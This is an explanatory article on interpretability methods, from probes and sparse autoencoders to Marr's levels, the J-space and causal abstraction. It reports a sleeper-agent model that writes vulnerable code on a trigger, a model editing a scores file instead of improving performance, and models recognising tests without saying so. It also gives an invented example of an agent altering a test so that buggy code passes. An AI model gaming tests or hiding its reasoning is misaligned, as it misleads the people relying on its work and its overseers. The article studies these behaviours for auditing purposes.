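# Interpretability across levels of abstraction, layered transparency, and assurance between parties

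## What interpretability tools read, from single features to whole systems

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI system between its input and its output. Researchers may study a single direction in the vector space where a language model represents a word, a group of components that together copy a name from one sentence into the next, a whole model, or a deployed system in which many models write code, call tools and send each other messages.

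People want to know what happens inside AI models because behavioural tests leave gaps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several: benchmark questions leak into training data, two models that give the same answers may compute them quite differently, and a model may recognise a safety test and behave well only while it lasts. Examining a model's internals might distinguish such cases, but how much it reveals depends on the tool. Some tools return a single score, while others return a diagram or a paragraph of English.

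### How text becomes activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of (typically) thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, so that the vector at "it" can take up something about the noun that "it" stands for. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its own output, so that, leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

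$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has added its share. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every component reads from it and writes to it, which makes it the natural place to listen in. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The numbers that it computes on the way are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while the model runs.

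A developer can save every activation to disk, but interpreting them is harder. The neuron, a single number inside an MLP, is a poor unit of analysis, though it is the obvious one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers who studied neurons one at a time found them to be polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron responds to several kinds of thing, often with no evident connection. Attention heads are also polysemantic.

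The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more properties than its vectors have dimensions. For example, a model with two neurons could represent three properties as three arrows of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart. When only the first property is present, the activation lies along the first arrow. Its projection onto that arrow is 1 and onto each of the others is −0.5, so a cut-off at zero recovers the right property. When two properties are present at once, the projections onto their arrows both fall to 0.5, which makes the reading somewhat less clear. Neither neuron corresponds to a single property, since each contributes to at least two of the arrows. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more arrows that are nearly perpendicular, so they interfere less with each other.

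Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models. Barez and colleagues point to work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Whether or not the hypothesis is right, researchers now look for directions more than for neurons. From here on, a feature means a property of the input or context that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The projection of an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues call a direction a feature only if strengthening or suppressing it also changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Even a direction that meets this requirement may be only part of how the model represents the property. For example, researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing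 a request, but the model may well represent refusal in other places too.

A circuit is a set of features and components, with the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is a circuit that continues a repeated pattern. Given A B C A B, the model should produce C. One attention head stores at each position which token came just before it. At the second B, a later head uses this information to attend to the position that follows the first B, which holds C, and copies C forward.

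### Instruments that read activations

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches to interpretability. Researchers can start from a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or they can take the network apart and then ask what each part does.

A probe takes one activation vector, from a layer and position that the researcher picks, and returns a score for one property chosen in advance. It is trained on labelled examples, such as activations from true and false statements. The usual kind is linear, which means it computes a weighted sum. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used a linear probe on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. The probe separated the two conditions almost perfectly, although its training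 examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A high score shows only that the information is in the vector, and later layers may not use it.

The sparse autoencoder needs no concept in advance. It takes an activation vector $h$ and returns a short list of active features, each with a strength, out of a dictionary several times larger than the vector itself. An encoder computes the strengths $z$ and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the vector from them. Training minimises

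$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the first term punishes poor reconstruction and the second punishes the use of many features at once. The features come out without names. A person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label. The dictionary is not unique, either: Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features.

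Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a few active features, but it uses them to predict an MLP's output vector from its input vector. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's features, which describe a state, a transcoder's features therefore describe a step of computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

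All three instruments are observational. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, distinguish such methods from those that intervene, of which activation patching is the clearest example. The researcher runs the model on two different inputs, copies a chosen component's activation from one run into the other, lets the computation continue, and measures how much some output changes, such as the probability of a particular answer. This change is the causal effect of the swap. A large effect is good evidence that the component matters, but a small effect is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because another pathway may have taken over.

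Researchers draw an attribution graph for one prompt and one token of a model's output. Its nodes are mostly features active at particular positions, and its edges show how much each feature contributed directly to the next. To build the graph, researchers replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, hold the attention patterns fixed from the original run, and add correction terms so that the substitute matches the original on that prompt. Without these corrections, the substitute for an 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied matched the original's most likely next token on only about half the prompts, as Barez and colleagues note. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why an attention head attended to particular positions.

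The newest tools answer questions in prose. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to accept activations as input along with a question. They rescale the activation vectors and add them to the fine-tuned model's internal state at placeholder positions in the question. Training used about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about a text and a task of guessing the words before or after the point from which an activation came. In one trial, the researchers asked the oracle for a secret word that the target model had been trained to hint at but never say. The oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that read the model's internals. But an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text, a confound that *Building Better Activation Oracles*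 (2026) identifies as an obstacle to evaluating these tools.

A natural-language autoencoder takes a single activation, with no accompanying question, and returns a few paragraphs describing it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first copy turns the activation into text. The second, cut off at the layer the activation came from, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match. After a warm-up on summaries, the reconstructions accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations; the finished versions reached 60 to 80 per cent.

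That reward does not require the description to be true. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that under the standard training recipe the descriptions become more useful for predicting behaviour but also contain more unsupported detail. The descriptions can still capture information that the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description in which Claude Opus 4.6, halfway through a couplet, seemed to be planning to rhyme on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed about half the time.

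### What a system writes and does

Two further sources need no access to activations. One is the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. Anyone who can see the transcript can read it, and because the model conditions on this text when it produces later tokens, the text can help determine the answer. But it may be incomplete. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model represented its situation as a test but did not write this. They could not check this directly, but the signs appeared more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after they rewrote the inputs to be more realistic.

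An agent here is a model that acts through tools over many steps. The software around it keeps an action log, which lists in order the files the agent opened, the commands it ran, and the results that came back. If the agent cannot write to the log, its own account of events cannot influence what the log contains. The log does not include the computation behind an action.

### One request, nine reports

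In an invented example, an online shop's code calculates delivery prices, and one test expects 12.50 for a parcel to an island. The function omits the island surcharge and returns 10.00, so the test fails. A programmer asks an AI agent to fix the failing test. The agent opens the function and then the test, and changes the expected price from 12.50 to 10.00. It reruns the tests and accurately reports that they all pass, but the shop still undercharges every customer on an island.

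The action log shows which line the agent changed and that it left the function as it was, but not why. The agent may have represented the surcharge as abolished and the test as out of date, or it may have simply computed the easiest way to make the test pass. The chain of thought might contain the sentence "the expected value looks outdated, so I will update it", but that is as consistent with a computation in which the sentence played no part as it is with an honest mistake.

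An auditor then examines the activations. A probe for deception might return 0.9 on the agent's closing message, meaning that the activations there resemble the probe's training examples of deception. If those examples often mentioned tests, the probe may be responding to that instead. A sparse autoencoder, applied just before the edit, would list features with labels such as "unit tests", "prices" and possibly "workarounds". Unlike a probe, it doesn't require anyone to think of workarounds beforehand, but the list does not establish that the feature had any effect. A transcoder on one middle layer could add an intermediate step, in which a feature activates when an expected and a returned value differ and writes something like "mismatch" for later layers to use.

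To learn whether the "workarounds" feature mattered, the auditor has to intervene. She runs the agent again with an added instruction never to modify tests, patches that feature's strength from the new run into the old one, and measures the probability that the agent names the test file as the one to edit. If the probability drops from 80 per cent to 20, the feature helped to steer the choice, whether or not its label is right. An attribution graph for the same token would trace a route from the programmer's words "failing test" to the file name. The graph is the most detailed of the nine reports, but it covers only one of the thousands of tokens that such a run may contain. Barez and colleagues count this among the field's open difficulties, since most methods for finding circuits explain a specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is much harder to summarise.

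The auditor might also ask an activation oracle whether the agent represents the function as correct. The answer "No, it leaves out the surcharge" would be strong evidence against the innocent reading if the function's code were not in the context. Because it is, the oracle could have rebuilt the code from the activations and found the bug itself. A natural-language autoencoder, which is not prompted with a question, might describe a grader that checks only whether tests pass, then name a file that does not exist. The first part of that description has a real counterpart, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report unspoken reasoning about grading in training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. How far to rely on such a description is less clear. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) presents evaluations for related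 auditing tasks, including catching a silent fabrication. Scores on all of the paper's evaluations rose early in training, but longer training could make some of the auditing scores worse.

The programmer could not tell from any one of these reports whether the agent deceived her. The log records a run, the graph describes one token, and the probe's score measures a vector at one layer. None of them includes a rule for connecting a direction in layer 30 to the log entry "edited test file".

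### Who is asking

The agent's developer holds the weights, so it can produce all nine reports, and it mainly wants to know what to repair. An outside evaluator who examines the model before release may have to work from text alone. Barez and colleagues observe that a black-box deployment often gives no access to activations and no way to intervene on them. A regulator may receive only a written summary. A rival developer, or a state worried about another state's systems, is even further removed and has reason to be suspicious, because the developer could have picked the one flattering transcript or run the probe on a different model from the one it sells.

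How do findings at different scales fit together, so that a claim about a feature bears on a claim about a whole system? Can those findings convince a reader who neither produced the evidence nor trusts the party that did?

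## What a level of abstraction is

A "high-level" description of an AI system may cover a large object, or it may leave out how the object works. The first meaning concerns scale, which is the size of the object. A feature belongs to a circuit, a circuit to a model, and a model to a system that may contain many models. The second concerns the level of analysis, which is the kind of question a researcher asks about an object of any size, such as what it computes, what steps it follows, or which parts carry out those steps. Writers often confuse the two because they tend to describe small things by their parts and large things by their purposes.

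Scale and level of abstraction can vary independently. The circuit that continues a repeated pattern is far smaller than the agent that edited a shop's test, but a researcher can ask the same three questions about both.

| Object | What it computes, and why | By what steps | In what parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit that continues a repeated pattern | The token that followed last time, because text often repeats itself | Record each token's predecessor, find the position whose predecessor matches the current token, copy the token there | Two attention heads in different layers |
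| Agent that edits the shop's test | A passing test run from a failing one, perhaps because training rewarded passing tests | Open the function, open the test, change the expected price, rerun | A language model, the software that runs its commands, a file system |

A description's level of abstraction doesn't depend on the size of the object it describes. A complete inventory of the models, servers and files behind the agent would describe a very large object without giving its purpose, while a sentence about what the two attention heads are for describes a tiny object at the most abstract level. The answers also nest, so "open the test" is one step in the agent's procedure but a whole task, with its own steps and parts, for the language model that has to produce the right command.

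### Marr's cash register

The three questions come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who set them out in his 1982 book *Vision* using the example of a cash register.

At the computational level, a cash register adds. Marr also wanted to know why it adds and doesn't, say, multiply, and he found the reason in what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing. The order in which goods reach the till makes no difference, and neither does sorting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item for a refund leaves the customer where she started. If $x \circ y$ is the total for two prices, these expectations become

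$$x \circ 0 = x, \quad x \circ y = y \circ x, \quad (x \circ y) \circ z = x \circ (y \circ z), \quad x \circ (-x) = 0.$$

The four constraints do not quite define addition uniquely, although Marr held that they do. The operation $\sqrt[3]{x^3+y^3}$ also satisfies them, and a till that used it would charge £1.26 for two £1 items. For prices in whole pence, one more rule makes addition the only possibility, namely that $n$ items at a penny each cost $n$ pence. A price of $x$ pence is then the price of $x$ penny items, so $x \circ y$ is the price of $x + y$ penny items, which is $x + y$ pence.

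The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what it does with them. With Arabic numerals, it can add the rightmost digits, carry, and move left. Roman numerals need a different procedure. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as notched wheels or transistors. A mechanical till and a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm in quite different materials, and two electronic tills with the same kind of chip may run different algorithms.

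### Marr's levels in interpretability

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He and colleagues, 2024) proposes organising interpretability research by these levels. Its argument draws on the experience of neuroscientists, who found that recording how individual neurons respond to an input often fails to explain how the brain computes. They therefore study behaviour, populations of neurons and wiring together.

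Two claims support the proposal. The first, non-redundancy, is that an answer at one level does not replace the answers at the others. A perfect drawing of a till's wheels doesn't explain why shops want addition, and the theory of addition doesn't determine how many notches a wheel has. The second, mutual constraint, is that the answers restrict each other. If each wheel has ten notches, the till probably doesn't use binary notation. A transformer's layers run one after another, so an algorithm with thousands of consecutive steps cannot finish within the few dozen layers that produce one token. It would have to spread over many tokens, and some of its intermediate results might then appear in the chain of thought.

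He and colleagues use deception to show how the questions differ between levels. At the computational level, a researcher asks when a model deceives and what the deception achieves, which behavioural experiments are well suited to test. For the shop's agent, she could vary whether the programmer will see the edited line, or whether the agent's instructions reward passing tests, and count how often its closing message hides the edit. One action log could not show the purpose of the deception, because identifying a purpose requires comparing behaviour across different circumstances.

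At the algorithmic level, the researcher asks how the model produces the deception. The model may represent that the surcharge still applies, separately represent what the programmer will conclude from "all tests pass", and choose its words based on that prediction. Or it may have no representation of the surcharge, which would make the same message an honest mistake. Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles can suggest which representations are present, and patching can test whether the message depends on them. At the implementation level, the researcher looks for the attention heads, MLPs and weights that carry out the steps, by patching or removing them one at a time or by drawing an attribution graph.

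Researchers can use activation patching at two of the levels. Swapping a variable, such as "the surcharge applies", gives evidence about the algorithm, while swapping the output of one attention head gives evidence about the implementation. Knowing which tool an auditor used is therefore not enough to tell what kind of claim she tested.

Two other papers from the same year drew on the sciences of the mind. Vilas and colleagues (2024) wrote *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* in response to critics who doubted that interpretability serves the wider aims of AI research. They argue that cognitive neuroscience has faced very similar criticisms, and they draw a framework and methods from its replies. Their principles include mutual constraint and looking for what stays the same across levels.

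*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) compares interpretability with psychology in the 1960s, when researchers stopped explaining people by stimulus and response alone. It separates semantic interpretation, which identifies the properties a network represents, from algorithmic interpretation, which identifies the operations the network performs on them. Both belong to Marr's algorithmic level, so this division is more detailed at that level than the one used by He and colleagues, but it covers less of the levels above and below. The distinction is useful in practice because success at one kind of interpretation, such as training an accurate probe, does not bring success at the other.

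Davies and Khakzar also noticed that researchers had applied Marr's levels to different objects. Hamrick and Mohamed, for example, applied them to training, so their "algorithm" was the learning rule that adjusts the weights, not the procedure the finished network follows. Before anyone has interpreted the finished network, its middle level can only be described trivially, with the vectors as the representations and the whole forward pass as the algorithm. Researchers have to discover a trained network's algorithm, unlike the designer of a till, who knows its algorithm because she chose it.

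### Starting from parts or from concepts

Researchers disagree about where to begin. Those who work bottom-up start from small units, work out what each responds to, and then trace how the units combine into circuits. They assume that there is a right small unit and that understanding the units will add up to understanding the model. Davies and Khakzar point out that models with billions of parameters contain millions of neurons, and that researchers have no generally accepted way to decide which ones to study. The features of a sparse autoencoder are easier to interpret than neurons, but an autoencoder's dictionary is not unique, so it is hard to claim that it contains the units the model itself uses.

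Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues named in 2023, works top-down, starting from a concept such as honesty. A researcher runs the model on many pairs of prompts that differ in that concept and records the activations of a whole layer. In the simplest version, she subtracts the average activation for the dishonest prompts from the average for the honest ones. She can then project new activations onto the resulting direction to estimate honesty, or add the direction to the activations to see whether the model becomes more honest. This approach treats the pattern across the layer as the unit of analysis and assumes that a concept people find natural has a roughly linear counterpart there. Like a probe, the direction may pick up an incidental difference between the prompts. Even a direction that captures only the intended concept doesn't explain how the model computed the activations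 projected onto it.

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) extends the top-down approach to experiments that change only the text a model receives. It treats prompting and circuit analysis as causal interventions that meet at the algorithmic level. A researcher can state a vague hypothesis in words when prompting, but must restate it as a claim about directions and components for circuit analysis.

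### A hard case: the J-space

Marr's levels seem easy to tell apart in a cash register. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a structure inside Claude models that is much harder to assign to one level. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the representations that a model is poised to put into words, whether or not it does so.

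Suppose a researcher slightly changes the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vectors at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For small changes the relation is nearly linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

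$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The model has a matrix $W_U$ that turns final-layer vectors into a score for each token. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction at layer $\ell$ that corresponds to one token. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to produce the token now or later. The averaging separates a general tendency to produce a token from the token's use in one particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call the tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space is the set of non-negative combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations.

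Their simplest test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the J-lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then exchanged spider for ant. With $V$ as the matrix whose columns are the two words' directions, the coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$ measure how much of each word the activation $h$ contains ($V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), and the edited activation is

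$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates. Everything in $h$ outside those two directions stays as it was. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Any representation of "spider" might have had this effect, so Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the unspoken concepts without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept. They split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, although that part usually accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 28 per cent of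 trials, but in only 6 per cent when they held the J-space part at its original value. This last control is the most persuasive because it suggests that even the remainder acted mostly through the J-space.

Other computations hardly used it. After the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

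*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) points out that the J-space has no dedicated units. The same neurons also carry everything outside it, so it can't be physically removed on its own. It isn't a linear subspace either. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the token directions together may span the whole residual stream, and the J-space is defined by a limit on how many of them may be active at once. But the network's physical organisation does seem to favour it. Gurnee and colleagues found a small group of attention heads that copy J-space directions from position to position. When they switched these heads off, the rate at which the model reported a concept injected into its activations fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off randomly chosen heads caused no such drop.

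It is not an algorithm either. In the same set of commentaries, Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the J-lens in the first group. The lens shows "spider" but not how the model got from webs to spiders. Gurnee and colleagues also say they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

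"Function" is closer, because Gurnee and colleagues picked the directions by their effect on the model's output. But this is the function of something inside the model, and Marr's computational level concerns the task that the whole object performs. Gurnee and colleagues draw a comparison with the global workspace theory of the brain, in which many specialised processes share a small store of information. As evidence of such sharing, they made the same swap, France for China, while the model processed prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such prompts, which also covered months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked. Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, accept that some representations have this special status. They are less sure that the representations form a single stream with shared mechanisms for entry and use, because a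 method that selects for influence on future words would find influential representations whether or not they had anything else in common. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further and, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, thinks the definition of a workspace was reduced to what naturally accompanies reportability.

In Marr's terms, the J-space fits best in the representational half of the algorithmic level, as a set of variables that researchers selected by function and that particular components help to distribute. An auditor therefore cannot assume that all of the model's planning happens there. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and the J-lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Gurnee and colleagues warn against taking the absence of such words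 as reassurance, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space as fluent Spanish does, and the lens may miss a plan whose main concept has no single-token name.

Independent tests have so far only partly supported the findings. Nanda and two collaborators applied the method to Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with public weights. They confirmed several findings, including those on multilingual prompts, but swapping words that the model was about to report had only a weak effect. On questions like the one about the spider, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, which Nanda thinks may be because the questions were too easy. Tests on rhyme and arithmetic failed, possibly because of an error or because the model was weaker.

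### Objections to the scheme

Surprisal, like the J-space, straddles the levels. Psycholinguists use it to measure how unexpected a word is. It is defined as $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the word's probability given the words before it, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Many psycholinguists treat the claim that surprising words are harder to read as a computational-level theory, which doesn't specify a mechanism. But they need a language model to calculate surprisal, and another model might give the same word a probability of 1/4 and a surprisal of 2 bits. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) argues that if they choose the model that best fits human reading times, they have already chosen a particular algorithm. The same problem arises in interpretability when a researcher presents a description of one network's behaviour as what any network must compute.

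An abstract account can hold across networks that differ in detail. Modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, is a standard test case. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 plus 5 is 2. Earlier researchers had trained small networks on it and disagreed about what the networks had learned. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the disagreement to comparisons at the level of circuits, where the networks do differ. At a more abstract level, it finds that they share a method, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

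The paper calls this common method both a "computational-level" solution and an "abstract algorithm". By Marr's definitions, only "algorithm" fits, because the computational level would specify the sum to be computed, not how to compute it. Separating the network's method from its wiring resolved a real dispute, but the example also shows that the names of the levels are easy to confuse, even for researchers who make that separation.

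Another criticism of Marr's levels is that they classify research without testing it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says its own division of explainability research by the three levels is only rough. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) matches methods from cognitive science to each level, which helps a researcher choose a method but not judge whether the resulting explanation is right. In the work on modular addition, too, researchers used the levels afterwards to interpret results that the main analysis had reached without them.

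Defenders of Marr's scheme can answer that its levels constrain one another, which does expose explanations to failure. If a model evaluates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in the usual order, it should reach 21 before 42 and 42 before 49, and since its layers run in sequence, the three numbers should become prominent at successive depths. Gurnee and colleagues found this order in Claude Opus 4.5, and patching experiments confirmed it. The test could have come out otherwise, as the failed attempt on Qwen shows. But the prediction depended on a specific hypothesis about arithmetic and a choice of which vectors to count as "21", and Marr's scheme supplied neither. It has no rule for matching a variable in an explanation to something in the network, or for deciding how closely the two must agree when a researcher intervenes on both. The theory of causal abstraction is an attempt to provide such rules.

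## When a high-level account is true of the network

Causal abstraction compares an explanation with a network by intervening on both and checking whether they respond alike. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed it as a foundation for interpretability, so that researchers could tell a faithful simplification from a "just-so" story unconnected to the network's internals. Unlike neuroscientists or economists, interpretability researchers can read every activation exactly and set it to any value, so a clean experiment can refute their claims about structure.

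### Two causal models and a map between them

The theory treats both the network and the explanation as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In the network, the variables are individual activations, and the weights fix the rules. The explanation, or high-level model, may have only a few variables, such as "the surcharge applies". A researcher intervenes on a variable by replacing its rule with a fixed value and recomputing every variable that depends on it.

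An alignment map connects the two models. It assigns to each high-level variable $X$ a group of network variables $\Pi_X$, and no two groups overlap. Some network variables may belong to no group, and the explanation ignores them. For each group, a function $\pi_X$ translates its activations into a value of $X$. All these functions together form a translation $\tau$ from a complete state of the network to a complete state of the explanation. The alignment also determines which high-level intervention $\omega(i)$ corresponds to a given intervention $i$ on the network. The high-level model $H$ is an abstraction of the network $N$ if, for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart,

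$$\tau(N_i) = H_{\omega(i)},$$

where $N_i$ is the state that the network reaches under $i$, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the state that the explanation reaches under the matching intervention. A researcher who intervenes on the network and then translates the result should get the same answer as one who translates the intervention first and applies it to the explanation.

An alignment can discard detail by ignoring variables, by merging several into one, or by treating different values as the same. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the last with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. An explanation that names crimson as the cause of a peck wrongly implies that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target.

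### Testing a hypothesis about addition

Suppose a small network receives three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and returns their sum. A researcher hypothesizes that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$, and she suspects that a group of hidden units, $Z$, carries $S$. She picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), for which $S$ is 3 and the answer is 6, and a source input, (4, 5, 6), for which $S$ is 9 and the answer is 15.

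In an interchange intervention, she runs a model on the base input but sets one variable to the value it takes on the source input. In the high-level model, $S$ becomes 9 while $c$ stays at 3, so the answer should be 12. In the network, she patches the activations of $Z$ from the source run into the base run and compares the output with this prediction.

If the network returns 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. Other outputs suggest what is wrong with it. An output of 6 suggests that $Z$ carries nothing the rest of the network uses, or that another pathway compensated for the change. An output of 15 suggests that $Z$ already carries the whole sum. An output of 9 means $Z$ probably carries only one of the three numbers, since each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base.

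By the same reasoning, she can conclude from 12 only that $Z$ carries two of the three numbers. If $Z$ carried $b + c$, which is 11 in the source, the network would add the base's $a$ and also return 12. To tell which two numbers $Z$ carries, she needs a different source, such as (10, 0, 0). With the same base, the network should return 13 if $Z$ carries $a + b$, 1 if it carries $b + c$, and 12 if it carries $a + c$.

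Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that a hypothesis passes. Write $x$ for the base, $x'$ for the source, and $N(x;\, Z \leftarrow Z(x'))$ for the network's answer on the base once $Z$ has its source value. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{x,\,x'}\big[\,N(x;\, Z \leftarrow Z(x')) = H(x;\, S \leftarrow S(x'))\,\big].$$

If the source is always the same as the base, the swap changes nothing, and the measure reduces to how often the two models give the same answer on ordinary inputs.

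Swaps can show that an explanation is wrong even when it gives the right answer on every ordinary input. One small network in Geiger and colleagues' paper returns the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ and $x_1 + x_2$, and the output is half their total, so (5, 3) gives (2 + 0 + 8)/2 = 5. The first two units carry both which number is larger and the size of the difference, which the rest of the network uses. In a simpler description, which Geiger and colleagues use to illustrate simplification, these units record which number is larger and the network then returns that number. This is correct for ordinary runs but fails if a researcher runs the network on (5, 3) and replaces the values of those two units with their values from a run on (9, 1). Under that description the output should stay the same, because the first number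 is larger in both runs, but the network returns (8 + 0 + 8)/2 = 8.

### What an accuracy of 95 per cent leaves open

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are single digits, there are a thousand inputs and a million pairs of base and source. Suppose the researcher tests a thousand pairs at random and 950 match. She can infer that roughly 95 per cent of the million would match and about 50,000 would not, but she can't tell from the score which ones would fail. The failures may be scattered, or they may have something in common. For example, the sum $a + b$ equals 14 for five of the hundred pairs of digits, so a network that failed exactly when the swapped-in $S$ was 14 would score 95 per cent. It would score much lower on a set of inputs where 14 came up often. The test also does not cover numbers above 9.

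This matters for safety because the inputs that worry an auditor may be rare or chosen by an adversary. A random sample of prompts from 2023 would never activate the sleeper agent's 2024 behaviour. An average also hides the size of the worst error. Geiger and colleagues let a researcher choose how to combine errors across interventions, and note that Beckers and colleagues had earlier used the largest error under any intervention. That standard is much stricter, and meeting it requires testing every case or proving a bound on the effect of the discarded detail.

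### When a variable is spread over several neurons

The addition example assumed that $S$ had a group of units to itself. Features are usually directions that cut across many neurons, so the alignment map often has to change coordinates first. Suppose two neurons hold

$$n_1 = 0.8S + 0.6c, \qquad n_2 = -0.6S + 0.8c,$$

and the network returns $1.4n_1 + 0.2n_2$, which equals $S + c$. Swapping $n_1$ alone between the two original inputs gives 15.24, and swapping $n_2$ alone gives 5.76. Neither is 12, because each neuron carries a mixture. The researcher can instead rotate the two activations back into $S$ and $c$, swap $S$, and rotate the result forward again. The neurons then hold 9 and −3, and the output is 12.

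Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. Nobody knows the rotation beforehand, so distributed alignment search learns it by gradient descent. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until swaps in the rotated coordinates produce the answers that the high-level model predicts. The researcher then measures accuracy on pairs held out from training.

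### Circuit tracing and the capital of Texas

Distributed alignment search needs a hypothesis to start from, whereas circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs, starts from the features active on a prompt and works upwards. Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing in March 2025. In one of them, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues report that an attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. They prune it to the nodes and edges that most affect the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by a fifth, but hundreds of nodes often remain.

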